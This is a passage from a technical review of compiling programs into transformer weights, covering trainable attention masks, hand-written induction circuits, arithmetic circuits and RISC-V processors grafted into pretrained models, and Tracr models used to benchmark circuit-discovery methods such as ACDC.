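On parity, the query-key and mask versions started equally close to the pattern, so a worse starting copy doesn't explain why the query-key versions failed. Ma and colleagues then tracked how far the attention moved, using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The divergence had reached about 2.8 in both query-key versions by the tenth of 90 passes through the data, but was only 0.05 in the mask version at the end of training.

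Their explanation starts from the gradients. Let pᵢ be the share of attention that goes to token i, q the query, kⱼ the key of token j, and mⱼ its mask entry. Then

∂pᵢ/∂kⱼ = pᵢ(δᵢⱼ − pⱼ) × q/√d

∂pᵢ/∂mⱼ = pᵢ(δᵢⱼ − pⱼ) × σ(−mⱼ)

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are the same token and 0 otherwise. Suppose the pattern divides attention equally between two tokens. For either of them, the shared factor is ½ × ½ = ¼. The key's gradient is then a quarter of q/√d, large enough for ordinary learning. The mask's gradient is a quarter of σ(−20), or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training can therefore easily upset the balance between allowed tokens through the keys but hardly at all through the mask.

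Both gradients are tiny for the tokens that the pattern excludes, for the reason given in the derivation for Tracr's attention. But the query-key pattern can still change for those tokens, because its scores depend on the token vectors as well as the weights. As training changes those vectors, the same query and key matrices produce different attention. A mask entry, by contrast, adds the same amount to a score whatever the token vectors are.

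Ma and colleagues used the Adam optimizer for these tasks, and Adam can turn small gradients into fairly large steps. The stored numbers could therefore change a lot while the attention pattern stayed almost the same. If an allowed entry fell from 20 to 10, for example, the score would change by less than 0.0001.

A weaker mask didn't work on parity. Starting values of ±5 gave 0% accuracy on the unseen cases, ±10 gave 59% but varied widely between seeds, and ±20 gave 100%. A frozen mask succeeded in four of five runs. So the prior that worked on parity was close to a hard restriction on what the network could attend to. On images, where the pattern is only roughly right, the trainable mask did better than the frozen one, scoring 82.1% versus 79.8% on CIFAR-100.

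On the neighbours task, the version fitted by decomposition ended up far from its starting pattern, yet it averaged 59% on unseen cases (with a standard deviation of 41 points). After ten passes, its attention had moved much less than that of the version fitted by gradient descent, which scored almost zero. Perhaps the starting pattern sometimes lasted long enough to steer training before it disappeared.

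A large practical drawback of the mask is that someone has to know which tokens should interact. For the majority task, the researchers knew which wrong rule the network would prefer and blocked the interactions that rule depends on. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge is much harder to get for language.

### Three circuits competing for one job

Starting weights can also determine which of several equivalent circuits a network learns. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, trained transformers with three layers and one head per layer to complete repeated pairs of tokens. The task requires an earlier head that copies each token to the next position and a later head that finds the match. These heads can be in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3.

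The researchers varied the starting strength of two connections, one that lets layer 2 match against what layer 1 copied and one that lets layer 3 match against what layer 2 copied:

| Winning circuit | Starting weights that seemed to favour it |
|---|---|
| Layers 2 and 3 | A strong connection between layers 2 and 3 |
| Layers 1 and 3 | A strong connection between layers 1 and 2 |
| Layers 1 and 2 | Both connections strong |

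Only the first result is expected. The circuits that use layer 1 share its head, so strengthening one also helps the other. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 competes with both for the same heads. Musat and colleagues suggest that strengthening it holds back the circuit in layers 1 and 3, which allows the one in layers 1 and 2 to develop. A developer who installs part of a circuit could therefore promote a different one.

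The paper also has a more encouraging theorem for people who write weights by hand. Musat and colleagues list basic operations such as "attend to the previous position" and "match this token against what head 1 copied". If the weights that control attention and output start as a weighted sum of these operations, gradient descent keeps them in that form. A network with two layers and one head per layer has only 28 such operations, so 28 numbers describe those weights throughout training. MadHatter's named directions would keep their meaning in a network like this. But the theorem assumes interchangeable tokens, fixed value weights and gradients averaged over all possible inputs, and real training doesn't meet these conditions.

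A second theorem describes how learning an easy solution can slow the learning of a general one. Suppose a network has memorized that "Alan" is usually followed by "Turing". The memorized answer is already right for most examples, so those examples no longer train the network to look back through the text. The gradient for the induction circuit shrinks to a fraction f_r + (1 − f_r)f_v of its former size, where f_r is the share of rare tokens and f_v is how often a common token has an unusual successor. If both are 10%, the fraction is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. A compiled component that handles most of the training data would presumably slow the learning of any better algorithm in the same way.

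### Installing an induction head

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tested the effect of giving a network some or all of an induction circuit from the start. It did this by clamping, or replacing the network's internal values with ideal ones throughout training. Without clamping, a two-layer network stayed at 50% accuracy for a long time and then improved suddenly.

Clamping only the earlier head's attention to the previous token made little difference, and the sudden improvement still came after about 200,000 training steps. When the researchers also supplied the copied token, it came after about 75,000. When they supplied everything up to and including the match, so that the network only had to learn to copy the answer, the error fell smoothly from the start.

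Supplying one part of a three-part circuit may achieve little, because each part learns slowly until the others work. Suppose success depends on the product of three numbers, a, b and c, one for each part, and the error is ½(1 − abc)². The gradient for a is then −(1 − abc)bc. If all three numbers start at 0.1, the gradient's size is about 0.01. Setting c to 1 raises it to about 0.1, and setting both b and c to 1 raises it to 0.9.

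Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, wrote a whole induction circuit into a language model with 127 million weights and then trained the model on English. This is close to the first experiment Ray proposed, with one function in place of a library. The circuit has four parts:

- Three heads in the first layer copy the current token into a reserved set of directions.
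- The first feed-forward layer writes the same vector at every position.
- Two heads use that constant vector to attend to the previous token, and copy it forward.
- Four later heads look for a place where the copied token matches the current one, and copy the token found there.

The constant vector is needed because of how the model represents position. It rotates pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle that grows with position, at a different speed for each pair. If the queries and keys are otherwise the same everywhere, the score depends only on the distance Δ between two tokens. The researchers set it to roughly

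score(Δ) = Σ Aₚ cos(θₚ(Δ − 1)) − C

where θₚ is the speed of pair p and Aₚ is its strength. Every cosine is largest at Δ = 1, the previous token. C equals the value of the sum at Δ = 2, so the score is positive for the previous token, zero for the one before it, and negative beyond that. In the induction heads, a matching token scores 12 on average, which is far softer than Tracr's 100.

For comparison, Fittschen and colleagues trained a "donor" model on 100 million words of English, kept its inner layers, and replaced everything tied to particular words with random weights. They also transplanted only parts of the donor into random networks. After 30 million words of further training, the results were:

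| Starting weights | Share of the donor's advantage |
|---|---|
| Random | 0% |
| Donor's first layer and six random later heads | 37% |
| Donor's first layer and its six circuit heads | 79% |
| Handwritten circuit | 102% |
| Whole donor | 100% |

Perplexity was 70.5 with the handwritten circuit and 88.4 with random initialization. The researchers kept the written weights at the same scale as the random ones, so unusually large weights don't explain the gain. But they used the donor to decide which heads to write and how strong to make them.

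The trained networks still had induction heads where the researchers had written them. In the parity experiments, by contrast, training quickly erased patterns set through the query and key weights. The training data differed in that completing repeated phrases constantly improves predictions of English text, whereas the parity data fitted the wrong rule as well as the right one. Training can erase what the data don't require, which is also the risk in the theorem in *ALTA*.

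The benefit is also short-lived. Randomly initialized models form their own induction heads after about 15 to 30 million words. The donor's advantage in perplexity fell from 45% after 10 million words to about 1% after 300 million. The researchers tested the handwritten circuit only at 30 million words, but it would probably do no better than the donor. Commercial language models train on trillions of words. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes another experiment, in which researchers kept resetting any head that turned into an induction head, and the network formed more of them than it would have in ordinary training.

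Setting a pattern by hand should help more in an architecture that is slow to learn it. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, replaces attention with a running summary of the text and has trouble learning to copy. In *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (2024), initializing one of eight Mamba layers to imitate attention made the network learn much faster and handle longer inputs better.

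### Training on generated data first

Training a network briefly on artificial data before any ordinary text can also give it useful structure. A common choice is Shuffle-Dyck, a made-up language of brackets in which every opening bracket must eventually close but pairs of different types may cross. According to Fittschen and colleagues, Hu and colleagues found in 2025 that this let a model with a billion weights reach its usual performance with a third fewer tokens of text.

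Nobody has to know which circuit the network needs or how to write it for a particular architecture. The data can also shape the feed-forward layers and many heads at once, while the methods above mostly set a few attention weights.

The gains are unreliable, though. Fittschen and colleagues cite a 2026 replication by Riazhskykh and colleagues in which the gains didn't hold up consistently across model sizes, tokenizers and languages. They also cite Stern and colleagues (2026), who found that the extra training did no better than using the same computing power to train on ordinary text. When added to the usual training, it helped only if there was little text, and the benefit depended on how the comparison model was initialized. Hand-set weights avoid most of this extra computation, because someone can write them once and reuse them.

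In Fittschen and colleagues' experiments, Shuffle-Dyck at first helped much less than English as a first stage of training. After 10 million words of further training, its best model had reduced perplexity by 11%, compared with 45% for English. But after 300 million words, the model that had started with 100 million words of Shuffle-Dyck had a perplexity of 32.2, compared with 32.9 for the English donor and 33.2 for a random start. The difference is small and comes from only one Shuffle-Dyck donor. That donor had no induction heads at the end of its Shuffle-Dyck training, so its advantage came from something else, which the researchers haven't identified and couldn't yet write by hand.

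## Adding compiled circuits to a pretrained language model

Most developers start from a pretrained language model, so they need to add any compiled component afterwards, a step called grafting. An induction head would be a poor choice for this, since trained models already have plenty. Exact arithmetic is a better choice, because small language models still make mistakes on long sums unless they can run code.

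### Why Tracr's weights don't fit

Tracr sets both the architecture and the weights of a plain transformer. Sah added arithmetic circuits to two ordinary models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 4B, which violate Tracr's assumptions in several ways.

Before a layer reads a residual vector, these models normalize it by multiplying it by λ, which is 1 divided by the root mean square of the vector's entries. According to Sah, λ can vary more than 250-fold between tokens and layers. A compiled "true", stored as 1, might therefore reach the next layer as 2 at one token and as 0.01 at another. A layer with its threshold at 1/2 would treat 0.01 as "false".

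The feed-forward layers also have no constant offsets, so they can't directly subtract the 1 in Tracr's AND, ReLU(x + y − 1). A circuit can reserve an entry that always holds 1 and subtract that instead, but normalization rescales this entry too. These layers also don't use ReLU. Each hidden unit takes two weighted sums of the input, passes one of them through the function SiLU(s) = s/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and multiplies the results. When λ is small, the output shrinks with λ². Sah proves that no single layer of this kind can turn a signal into a clean 0 or 1 at every λ.

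Tracr gives each position its own direction in the residual stream. Granite rotates its queries and keys, so a head can respond to the distance between tokens but not to their absolute positions, as in the induction circuit that Fittschen and colleagues wrote by hand. Three-quarters of Qwen3.5's attention layers use Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a running summary of the text rather than accessing individual earlier tokens.

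A trained model also has no empty directions for a circuit to use. Sah tried to make room by using singular value decomposition to choose which of Granite's 2,560 directions to clear. The circuit then solved 97.5% of its problems, but perplexity on ordinary text rose from 14.3 to 1,743, so the model could no longer write.

### Calling a compiled module through a gate

The easiest way round these problems is to leave the compiled network outside the language model. Weng and colleagues did this in *Mastering Symbolic Operations* (2024), with modules they call compiled neural networks. A gate determines whether the next token comes from the language model or from a module:

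p = (1 − g) × p_model + g × p_module

Here each p is a set of probabilities for the next token, and the gate g is 0 or 1. After "312 + 89 =", for example, the gate could switch to an addition module until the answer is complete.

*Tracr-Injection* points out that this method relies on handwritten rules for when to use the module, and questions what it offers over running ordinary code at the same moments. Sah describes the connection differently, as an adapter trained by gradient descent. In both descriptions, the language model gets the module's finished output, and the program's intermediate variables stay in a separate network.

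### Training GPT-2 to imitate a compiled program

*Tracr-Injection* is an attempt to get those variables into the language model itself, by training instead of by copying weights. The researchers compiled a program with Tracr, then trained GPT-2-large, an OpenAI model from 2019, to encode the program's variables in its own residual stream. The training objective is the sum of three terms with equal weight:

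- The first is the usual prediction error on the task.
- The second is the average over layers of 1 − cos(Wh, c). Here h is GPT-2's residual vector after a layer, c is the compiled model's vector after the matching layer, and W is a trained matrix that maps h into the compiled model's smaller space.
- The third is the KL divergence between the new model's predictions and the original GPT-2's on ordinary web text, which discourages the model from forgetting what it knew.

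The cosine term makes the variables recoverable, but GPT-2 could still encode them and compute its answers without using them. To discourage this, the researchers split each residual vector after the last imitating layer into the part that W reads and the remainder. During training, they replaced the remainder with the one from another example in the batch. This left the information needed for the right answer only in the part that held the program's variables.

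They compared this with fine-tuning that left out the cosine term and the swap:

| Task | Test examples | *Tracr-Injection* | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled brackets | Like the training data | 99.9% | 100% |
| | Almost balanced | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| | Three times as long | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| | One more type of bracket | 99.1% | 84.3% |
| Addition | Like the training data | 95.0% | 99.7% |
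| | Long chains of carries | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| | Four-digit numbers | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| Counting x's | Like the training data | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| | Nothing but x's | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| | Three times as long | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| | Every y replaced with a z | 4.6% | 3.0% |

The bracket results are what we would expect if the prior worked. Both models fitted the training data, but the one that had imitated the program did much better on cases the data didn't settle. (Shuffled brackets are the Shuffle-Dyck language that Fittschen and colleagues also used.) The advantage didn't extend to the other two programs. Replacing y's with z's ruined the model's count of x's, even though the number of x's stayed the same. The researchers conclude that the model stops representing the program's variables on inputs very unlike its training data.

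On familiar inputs, the output did depend on the variables. Adding noise to the directions that encode them reduced accuracy much more than adding noise to random directions. However, every experiment used the same random seed. Accuracy on unfamiliar inputs can vary greatly between seeds, as it did in Ma and colleagues' attention-mask experiments, so a gap of 10 or 20 points on one program isn't strong evidence.

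Imitation did little harm to the rest of the model. Perplexity on Shakespeare's plays rose from 569.7 to 572.4 at worst, but the model predicted Shakespeare so badly to begin with that this test could miss some damage.

### Widening the residual stream

Sah's method writes the circuit's weights directly. It first adds entries that only the circuit uses to every residual vector, 1,140 for Granite and 2,555 for Qwen. The new weights that would connect these entries with the language model's are all zero.

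Widening the vector would by itself damage the language model, because normalization averages over all the entries. For example, the vector (3, 4) has a root mean square of √(25/2), or 3.54, so normalization gives (0.85, 1.13). If the circuit adds two entries that are currently zero, the root mean square of (3, 4, 0, 0) is √(25/4), or 2.5, and the first two entries become (1.2, 1.6). Every layer now gets an input 41% too large, even though nothing in the language model has changed. Widening a vector from d to d + K entries has this effect in general, so Sah multiplies the language model's normalization weights by √(d/(d + K)). In the example this is √(2/4), or 0.71, which restores (0.85, 1.13).

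The correction for Qwen is almost the same as in this example because the circuit nearly doubles Qwen's width. Adding the circuit without the correction raised Qwen's perplexity on 30 documents from 29.8 to 275.9, while with the correction it was 29.84. The circuit's signals still add a little to the average, so Sah keeps them small.

The circuit's signals go through the same normalization, and λ is different at every token. Sah recovers a stored value x by comparing it with a reference entry that always holds 1. After normalization the two entries are λx and λ, so their ratio is still x. The difficulty is getting a feed-forward layer to divide. Sah uses a row of hidden units with scales a = e^(0.55k), for a range of whole numbers k. Each unit puts −aλ through SiLU and multiplies the result by −aλx, which gives

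x × t²/(1 + eᵗ), where t = aλ

This is close to zero when t is very small or very large and peaks when t is about 2.2. Neighbouring scales differ by a factor of 1.73. If λ falls by that factor, each unit outputs exactly what its neighbour did before, so the total across units stays the same. Multiplying the total by 0.669 gives x to within a few parts per million. Sah also tried a single scale, set for the typical value of λ, and arithmetic accuracy fell to 8.3% for Granite and 20.0% for Qwen.

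A yes-or-no decision takes two layers. The first layer produces a number that is large if the signal is above the threshold and almost zero if it isn't. The second divides this number by itself, in the same way as before, which gives 1 if the number is large and 0 if it is too small for any of the scales to register.

To move digits between tokens, Sah wrote attention heads for Granite that attend to positions a chosen distance away. If there is nothing at that distance, the head attends to its own position, which contributes nothing, much like Tracr's start token. In Qwen, the circuit uses a short convolution in the Gated DeltaNet layers and does not change the ordinary attention layers. Each convolution reaches three tokens back, and several in sequence reach nine.

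### How well the arithmetic circuit worked

Sah tested both models on 1,200 additions, subtractions and multiplications with numbers of up to six digits. The digits the circuit wrote were right 99.17% of the time in Granite and 100% in Qwen. Granite's errors came from rounding in the 16-bit number format that most language models use, and with 32-bit numbers it also reached 100%.

The paper's abstract compares these figures with 42.2% and 61.7% for fine-tuning, but the percentages for the circuit count only the part of the answer that the circuit itself writes. On a shared measure, the circuit's lead is slightly smaller:

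| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | With the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.2 3B | 24.7% | 42.2% | 96.7% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 73.7% | 61.7% | 99.7% |

Fine-tuning made Qwen worse than before, so it was a weak baseline. It trained a small adapter on 12,800 examples for 400 steps, and a better recipe would surely have worked better. In tests with a sum in the middle of a sentence, models with the circuit also continued the surrounding text properly in 49 or 50 of 50 cases, while the fine-tuned models never did.

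The circuit handles only what its program covers. It leaves decimals, chains of several operations and numbers with seven or more digits to the language model, and it multiplies only when the answer fits in seven digits. It also does not handle "888+-25=", because the models' tokenizers merge the plus and the minus into one token. Grafted circuits never switched on by mistake in 11,134 tests with other kinds of text.

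Adding the circuits hardly changed the models' ordinary language ability. On 4,392 questions from five benchmarks, accuracy went from 56.5% to 56.9% for Granite and from 66.1% to 66.4% for Qwen. With an earlier version of the circuit, however, Granite's score on 60 school maths problems fell from 68% to 37%. Granite normally reads and writes numbers in chunks of up to three digits, but this version wrote one digit per token. In 18 of the 19 problems Granite newly got wrong, the circuit calculated correctly but the language model then misread the digits. Writing the answers in Granite's usual chunks fixed this.

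The circuits have only 1.33 million nonzero weights in Granite and 2.39 million in Qwen, less than 0.06% of either model. But a standard implementation has to widen every matrix and fill the rest with zeros, which is expensive. Sah therefore also wrote a version that stores and runs the circuit separately:

| | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, original model | 6.83 GiB | 7.94 GiB |
| Memory, padded with zeros | 13.55 GiB | 19.09 GiB |
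| Memory, circuit stored separately | 7.89 GiB | 10.65 GiB |
| Time to read 2,048 tokens, original model | 96 ms | 291 ms |
| Time, padded with zeros | 348 ms | 848 ms |
| Time, circuit stored separately | 130 ms | 434 ms |

### A computer in a small transformer

Like Tracr's programs, Sah's circuit can't repeat a step more often for longer inputs. A transformer can instead run a program with loops by spreading the work over many tokens. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a transformer built at the AI company Percepta that does this. It contains an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple instruction set that programmers can translate C and other languages into. The transformer reads a program as text and writes out the result of each instruction in at most five tokens.

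A transformer can't overwrite earlier tokens, so it has no memory of the usual kind. To find what the program stored at address i, an attention head has to pick out the right token from everything written so far. Percepta gives address j the key (2j, −j²) and looks up address i with the query (i, 1). The score is

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

which is highest when j = i. For address 3, the keys for addresses 2, 3 and 4 score 8, 9 and 8. The head takes the highest score outright, without a softmax, so a lead of 1 is enough.

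Each key has only two numbers, so it is a point on a plane, and the best match for a query always lies on the outer boundary of the points. A suitable data structure can find that match in a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. For a million tokens, this takes about 20 steps instead of a million comparisons. The transformer writes more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor, and it solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes by running a normal Sudoku program.

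The whole transformer has 7 layers and a residual stream of 36 dimensions. It isn't part of a language model and can't hold a conversation. Tzamos suggests pairing a transformer like this with a general model in the future, and expects developers to add abilities to AI systems the way they now add libraries to software.

### Processors inside Qwen

*Qwenputer* (Agrawal, 2026) adds a 32-bit processor to the language model Qwen3.5 4B. The processor uses RISC-V, a common open design, and occupies 11 new layers in front of the model's original 32. A compiler set all the new weights, and Qwen's own weights stayed the same.

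The processor uses the state of Gated DeltaNet layers as its memory. Each head in such a layer keeps a matrix, which it updates at every token. For one stored number, the update is

new = α × old + β × (input − α × old)

where the gate α determines how much the head remembers and the write strength β determines how far it moves towards the input. In normal use, both are somewhere between 0 and 1, so old values fade and blend with new ones. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, writing 10 over a 6 gives 8. Agrawal sets both to 1 and uses one-hot keys, each of which points to exactly one row. Writing 10 then gives exactly 10, and the other rows keep their values indefinitely. Unlike ordinary attention, this memory doesn't grow as the text gets longer.

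Each instruction takes a few tokens, which give the address to write to, the new value, and a signal to continue. The processor passed the official RISC-V tests and ran 18 million instructions without an error. Without further training, Qwen calls the processor by writing a request in the format it already uses for external tools, and the new layers write the reply.

Accuracy on three sets of arithmetic problems was about the same as with a real Python tool:

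| Problems | Qwen alone | With a Python tool | Qwenputer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division of large numbers | 72.5% | 95% | 97.5% |
| Multiplication of large numbers | 55% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Longer mixed multiplication and division | 90% | 97.5% | 100% |

According to PyTorchKR's *Qwenputer, Gated DeltaNet 상태를 RAM으로 취급하여 가중치에 RISC-V CPU를 넣은 실험적 모델* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum, each set has 40 problems, so the tool and the processor differ by one problem in each set. The merged model takes up 18.8 GB, more than twice as much as Qwen alone.

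Hobbyists quickly built more of these. In *nesformer*, dbreunig compiled the processor of the NES, a 1980s games console, into another Qwen3.5 model. Agrawal's follow-up, QwenPU, adds a unit for calculating with vectors, which lets the processor run a language model as a C program. The model is stories260K, which has 260,000 weights and writes children's stories. QwenPU uses about 53,000 of Qwen's tokens to produce one story token, or roughly 25,000 per character.

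### A trained story generator as a circuit

In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) removed the processor and compiled a story generator directly into the layers. The merged model produces one character per token. The generator is a trained network, unlike all the other compiled components here, which come from written programs.

The main obstacle was rounding. The 16-bit format in these models represents every whole number up to 256 exactly, but not 257, which it rounds to 256. Suppose a neuron should output 1 whenever its input z reaches a threshold θ. Chawla and Dhiman compute this as

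ReLU(z − θ + 1) − ReLU(z − θ)

If z is above the threshold by 4, the neuron outputs 5 − 4 = 1. If z is above it by 256, the output should be 257 − 256 = 1, but 257 is rounded to 256, so the output is 0 and the neuron fails to switch on. The generator was therefore trained with small whole-number weights and a limited number of connections, so that such large sums never occur. It has 5.7 million nonzero weights.

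The generator takes only the last 16 characters as input, so it also has a memory with eight parts. Each part records which character followed a given short sequence the last time that sequence appeared in the story. This memory is a handwritten version of what an induction head does, and it was in place while the rest of the generator trained. In short trial runs, it reduced the prediction error from 1.379 to 1.274 bits per character, so the generator learned to use a handwritten component in this case.

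The finished circuit takes up 40 layers in front of the 24 layers of Qwen3.5 0.8B. In runs of 300 characters, it produced exactly the same output as the generator running separately. But the stories are poor and lose track of their characters within a few sentences. On 2,000 test stories, the generator scored 1.145 bits per character, compared with 0.894 for stories260K. At those scores, the generator typically gives the correct next character a probability of about 45%, and stories260K gives it about 54%. LM² uses far less computation per character than QwenPU, but it runs a worse model.

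Adding the circuits leaves Qwen's behavior mostly unchanged. In 15 of 16 tests, it continued a prompt with the same 32 tokens as the original model. The modified model itself classifies whether a message asks for a story, and it was right for 56 of 60 messages. It wrongly sent the other four to the generator, including requests for a haiku and for the history of the Eiffel Tower.

The merged model takes up 18.1 GB. Qwen3.5 0.8B takes up about 1.6 GB at two bytes per weight, and the generator would take up about 11 MB on its own, so almost all of the merged model is padding. With Qwen3.5 4B as the host, the merged model takes up about 56 GB.

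### Training after the merge

None of the projects that put compiled weights into a pretrained model trained it afterwards:

| Project | Compiled weights inside a pretrained model? | Gradient training of the combined model |
|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues' modules | No, beside it | An adapter, according to Sah |
| *Tracr-Injection* | No, the model imitates them | Yes |
| Sah's arithmetic circuit | Yes | None |
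| Qwenputer | Yes | None |
| LM² | Yes | None, only of the generator before compilation |
| Percepta's interpreter | No language model involved | None |

These circuits still work after grafting, but nobody knows whether they would still work after fine-tuning, and there are reasons to doubt it. Qwenputer's memory needs a gate of exactly 1. If training lowered it to 0.999, a stored value would fall to 37% of its size after 1,000 tokens, and programs often run for much longer. Sah found that storing the circuit's weights with only 8 bits of precision ruined its calculations, which suggests that the weights can't tolerate even modest changes. Lehmann's game networks were similarly fragile.

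A developer who froze the circuit would also have to freeze the zero weights that separate it from the language model, because training could otherwise turn them into connections that leak noise into the calculation. Sah's circuit already works across a 250-fold range in the size of its inputs, and fine-tuning the language model around it would probably not push λ outside that range.

### Why not just run the code?

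A language model that needs to multiply two numbers can call a calculator. The objection to Weng and colleagues' gate therefore applies to every project in this section, and the projects' own results mostly support it. Sah tested a short Python program that finds arithmetic in the text and calculates the answer. It scored 100% on the same 1,200 problems without adding weights or using extra graphics card memory. Agrawal's processor only matched a Python tool. Chawla and Dhiman acknowledge that a separate small model could run on the same computer, would be easier to update, and might need fewer resources.

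Compiled computers are also slow. Percepta's interpreter generates 30,000 tokens per second and needs up to five tokens per instruction, so it may run only about 6,000 instructions per second, while the processor it runs on executes billions.

Sah argues that some organisations can't let a language model run outside code, because doing so gives attackers another way in, and that a circuit in the weights avoids this. The advantage is real but narrow, because a fixed calculator that accepts only numbers would be nearly as safe. Some models with added circuits also still need outside code. Qwenputer needs a separate driver program to load its software and hide the processor's working from Qwen, and LM² needs one to manage the switch between Qwen and the generator.

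Tzamos argues that an external tool is opaque because the model sends it a problem and gets back only an answer, while a compiled interpreter writes out every step. But an ordinary interpreter can also record every step, and a developer could paste that record into the text.

A better reason to put a program in the weights would be to let the rest of the network use its intermediate results, such as the carries in a sum, and to let training build on them. The differentiable libraries attached to Llama at least let gradients pass through the program, but the grafted circuits don't. They add a capability without giving the model a prior, because zeros separate Sah's circuit from the language model's entries, and Qwen reads the answers from Agrawal's processor as text, as it would read a tool's reply.

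Testing whether the circuit acts as a prior would require opening some of those connections. A developer could let Qwen's later layers read the carries and partial sums of a frozen circuit, then fine-tune the model to find the mistake in a worked calculation. If it learned this from fewer examples than either a model with a Python tool or one with a scrambled circuit of the same size, the compiled weights would be helping the model learn in a way that ordinary code can't.

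## Compiled models as test cases for interpretability methods

Interpretability methods need a network to examine, so ordinary code can't replace a compiled model in testing them, though it can replace most grafted circuits. Lindner and colleagues built Tracr partly for such tests. They suggest using its models to test probes, for example, or techniques that trace which internal values cause an output. The written program is the ground truth, so researchers can check whether a method's explanation is correct.

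For trained networks, where the correct answer isn't known, researchers usually test interpretability methods against a circuit that others have worked out by hand. The best-studied one is in GPT-2 small and completes sentences like "When Ann and Bob went to the shop, Ann gave a drink to" with "Bob". Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this circuit in their tests but warned that such circuits probably include unnecessary connections and miss important ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, later found that some parts of GPT-2 outside the published circuit affect the answer more than some parts inside it. If a new method disagrees with a handmade circuit, it's therefore hard to know which is wrong.

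### Scoring a proposed circuit

Circuit discovery treats a network as a graph. The nodes are the input, attention heads, feed-forward layers and output, and an edge means that one node's output feeds into a later node. The goal is to find the edges the network needs for a task.

The compiled fraction program has four layers with one node each. Together with the input and the output, that makes six nodes and 15 possible edges. The program needs only four of them. Suppose a method also proposes four edges, but gets one wrong:

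| Edge | Needed? | Proposed? |
|---|---|---|
| Input to first feed-forward layer (carries the tokens) | Yes | Yes |
| First feed-forward layer to second attention layer (carries `is_x`) | Yes | Yes |
| Second attention layer to output (carries `frac_prevs`) | Yes | Yes |
| Input to second attention layer (carries the positions) | Yes | No |
| Input to output | No | Yes |
| The other ten edges | No | No |

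Precision is the share of proposed edges that are correct, and recall is the share of correct edges that the method proposed. Both are 3/4 here.

Most methods give every edge a score and keep the edges above some threshold. Lowering the threshold keeps more true edges but also more false ones. To avoid depending on one threshold, researchers try many and plot recall against the share of false edges kept (1/11 in the example). The area under this curve (AUC) is 1 if every true edge scores higher than every false one, and about 0.5 if the scores are random.

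### Two compiled programs and a faulty answer key

Conmy and colleagues' method, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), works backwards from the network's output. At each edge, it replaces the information the edge carries with either zeros or what the edge carried when the network ran on a different input. It then measures how much the network's output changes and permanently removes the edge if the change is below a set threshold.

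Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on Tracr's fraction program and on a program that reverses a list. They used a finer graph than the one above, in which the correct circuits have 10 and 15 edges. They also adapted two older methods. Subnetwork Probing trains a mask that switches off as many nodes as possible without changing the output much, and Head Importance Scoring estimates each node's importance from gradients. These are the AUCs:

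| Method | Fraction, other input | Fraction, zeros | Reverse, other input | Reverse, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Subnetwork Probing | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Head Importance Scoring | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

ACDC recovered the compiled models' circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but poorly when it replaced them with activations from another input. Conmy and colleagues generally prefer the second method because it keeps activations realistic. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, traced the poor result to the reference circuits used to score ACDC.

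The edge that carries the positions shows what went wrong. Suppose the network is running on x a c x, and the replacement comes from a run on a x x c. The positions are 0, 1, 2 and 3 in both runs, so replacing them changes nothing and the edge seems useless. If the positions are replaced with zeros instead, the averaging head has no information about which tokens come earlier. All its scores become 0, so it spreads its attention evenly over the four letters and the start token, and the output is 2/5 at every position instead of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

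So even a method that measured every effect exactly would fall short of a perfect score. With values from another input, it would rank three of the four true edges at the top and give the fourth a score of zero, the same as the 11 false ones. Conmy and colleagues drew their curves pessimistically, in effect ranking the false edges first in a tie, so the method would get an AUC of 0.75 on the small graph. They knew that their own method could miss parts that depend only on position, and they describe randomizing the positions in the replacement runs to prevent this, but the scores were still low.

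Miller and colleagues made a new answer key containing only the edges that matter when the replacement comes from another input, and changed the two older methods to score edges instead of whole nodes. All three methods then recovered both circuits perfectly. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) reports the same result with a fourth method.

Whether the position edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out the positions counts as part of the task. The same ambiguity affects trained models, where it is much harder to notice. *Interpretability in the Wild* reported that its GPT-2 circuit for names preserved 87% of the model's preference for the right name with everything else removed. Miller and colleagues got scores above 100% and below 0% for the same circuit by making other reasonable choices about what to remove and what to put in its place. The compiled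 model was useful because anyone could read the program and see why the edge mattered in one test and not in the other.

But two programs can't show which method is best once several methods solve both perfectly. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) therefore assembled 121 compiled programs in *TracrBench*. They had hoped that language models would write most of them, but GPT-4 Turbo got only 57 of 101 right, though it got 96% right when writing the same algorithms in Python. Writing the programs should be a much smaller obstacle now that language models can write working transformer weights directly.

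### A decompiler that depends on tidy weights

A more serious problem is that compiled weights contain so many exact zeros that a poor method can pass the test. Someone could find all four edges of the fraction program, and no false ones, just by checking which nodes have nonzero weights that read another node's output. In a trained network, where almost no weight is exactly zero, the same check would return every possible edge.

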